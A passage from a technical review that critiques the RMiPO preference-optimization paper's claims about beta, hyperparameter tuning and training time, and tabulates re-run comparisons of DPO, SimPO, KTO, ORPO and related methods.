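The method measures how much the prompt raises each answer's log-probability, which shows how specific the answer is to the prompt. D is the chosen answer's increase minus the rejected answer's. A pair with a large D is easy and gets a small margin, so it loses influence early. The margin is largest when D is zero or negative.

RMiPO still has a β and two limits on γ, so it has more constants than DPO. Liao and colleagues argue that β needs no adapting because it only rescales the gradient. That is incorrect for their loss, since β is also inside the sigmoid. If γ = 1 and the responses in one pair differ in average log-probability by 0.2 and those in another by 1, the first pair has 2.4 times the weight of the second at β = 2 and about 2,200 times at β = 10. β also mattered in their own test, where DPO on Mistral did relatively well on MT-Bench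 only at β = 0.01 and scored below the SFT model at some other values.

Liao and colleagues write that they tuned every rival extensively, but their table suggests they did not. Its LC win rates for the starting models and for DPO match the SimPO paper's to the last digit in all four settings, and its win rates for SimPER match those in the SimPER paper. The table also repeats the SimPO paper's apparent mix-up between SLiC-HF and CPO on Llama base.

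| LC win rate | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama base | Llama instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| β-DPO | 15.7 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 43.4 |
| ε-DPO | 22.0 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 46.4 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 48.5 |
| RMiPO | 22.3 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 49.1 |

RMiPO leads DPO by 7.0 to 11.3 points here and differs from SimPER by 0.6 points or less. However, DPO with a well-chosen fixed β can reach scores similar to RMiPO's. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs, DPO scored between 22.5% and 24.5% on Mistral and 26.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. Those runs used a different judging set-up and, for Llama, a slightly newer model, so they don't prove that adapting β is useless, but they make the 2024 DPO scores a weak reference point.

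The practical argument for adaptation is that it reduces the time spent searching for hyperparameters. One RMiPO run took 6.75 hours, against about 8 for DPO and 6.17 for SimPO. Avoiding a 12-run search would save much more time than the hour or so per run saved over DPO, provided that the default constants carry over to new models and data. Liao and colleagues concede that β must first lie in a reasonable range.

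### The re-runs side by side

A negative figure means that the method named second scored higher.

| Study | Held equal | Comparison | Gap at usual, copied or misprinted values | Gap after tuning or correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues | SFT model, pairs, learning rate, β, epochs | KTO over DPO, reasoning average | 3.2 | 0.5 (corrected, still untuned) |
| Sun and colleagues, 8B | SFT model, pairs, learning rate | SimPO over DPO, win rate against SFT | – | 0.4 to 1.1 |
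| Sun and colleagues, 70B | SFT model, pairs, learning rate | SimPO over DPO, win rate against SFT | – | −5.2 to −2.1 |
| Wang, Cheng and colleagues, Mistral | data and preference settings, but not software | DPO over SFT, LC | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Wang, Cheng and colleagues, Mistral | data and preference settings, but not software | SimPO over DPO, Arena-Hard | 10.9 | −6.7 |
| Wang, Cheng and colleagues, Llama | data and preference settings, but not software | SimPO over DPO, LC | 6.2 | 9.1 |
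| Dokmeci and colleagues | instruct model, pairs, five epochs | best preference method over SFT, GSM8K | – | 0.9 to 6.5 |
| Dokmeci and colleagues | instruct model, pairs, five epochs | ORPO over SFT, GSM8K | – | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| Oh and colleagues | SFT start on the chosen answers | online DPO over SFT, strong judge | – | wins 50–60% (SFT untuned) |
| Liao and colleagues | nominal settings only, with copied scores for DPO | RMiPO over DPO, LC | 7.0 to 11.3 | not tested |
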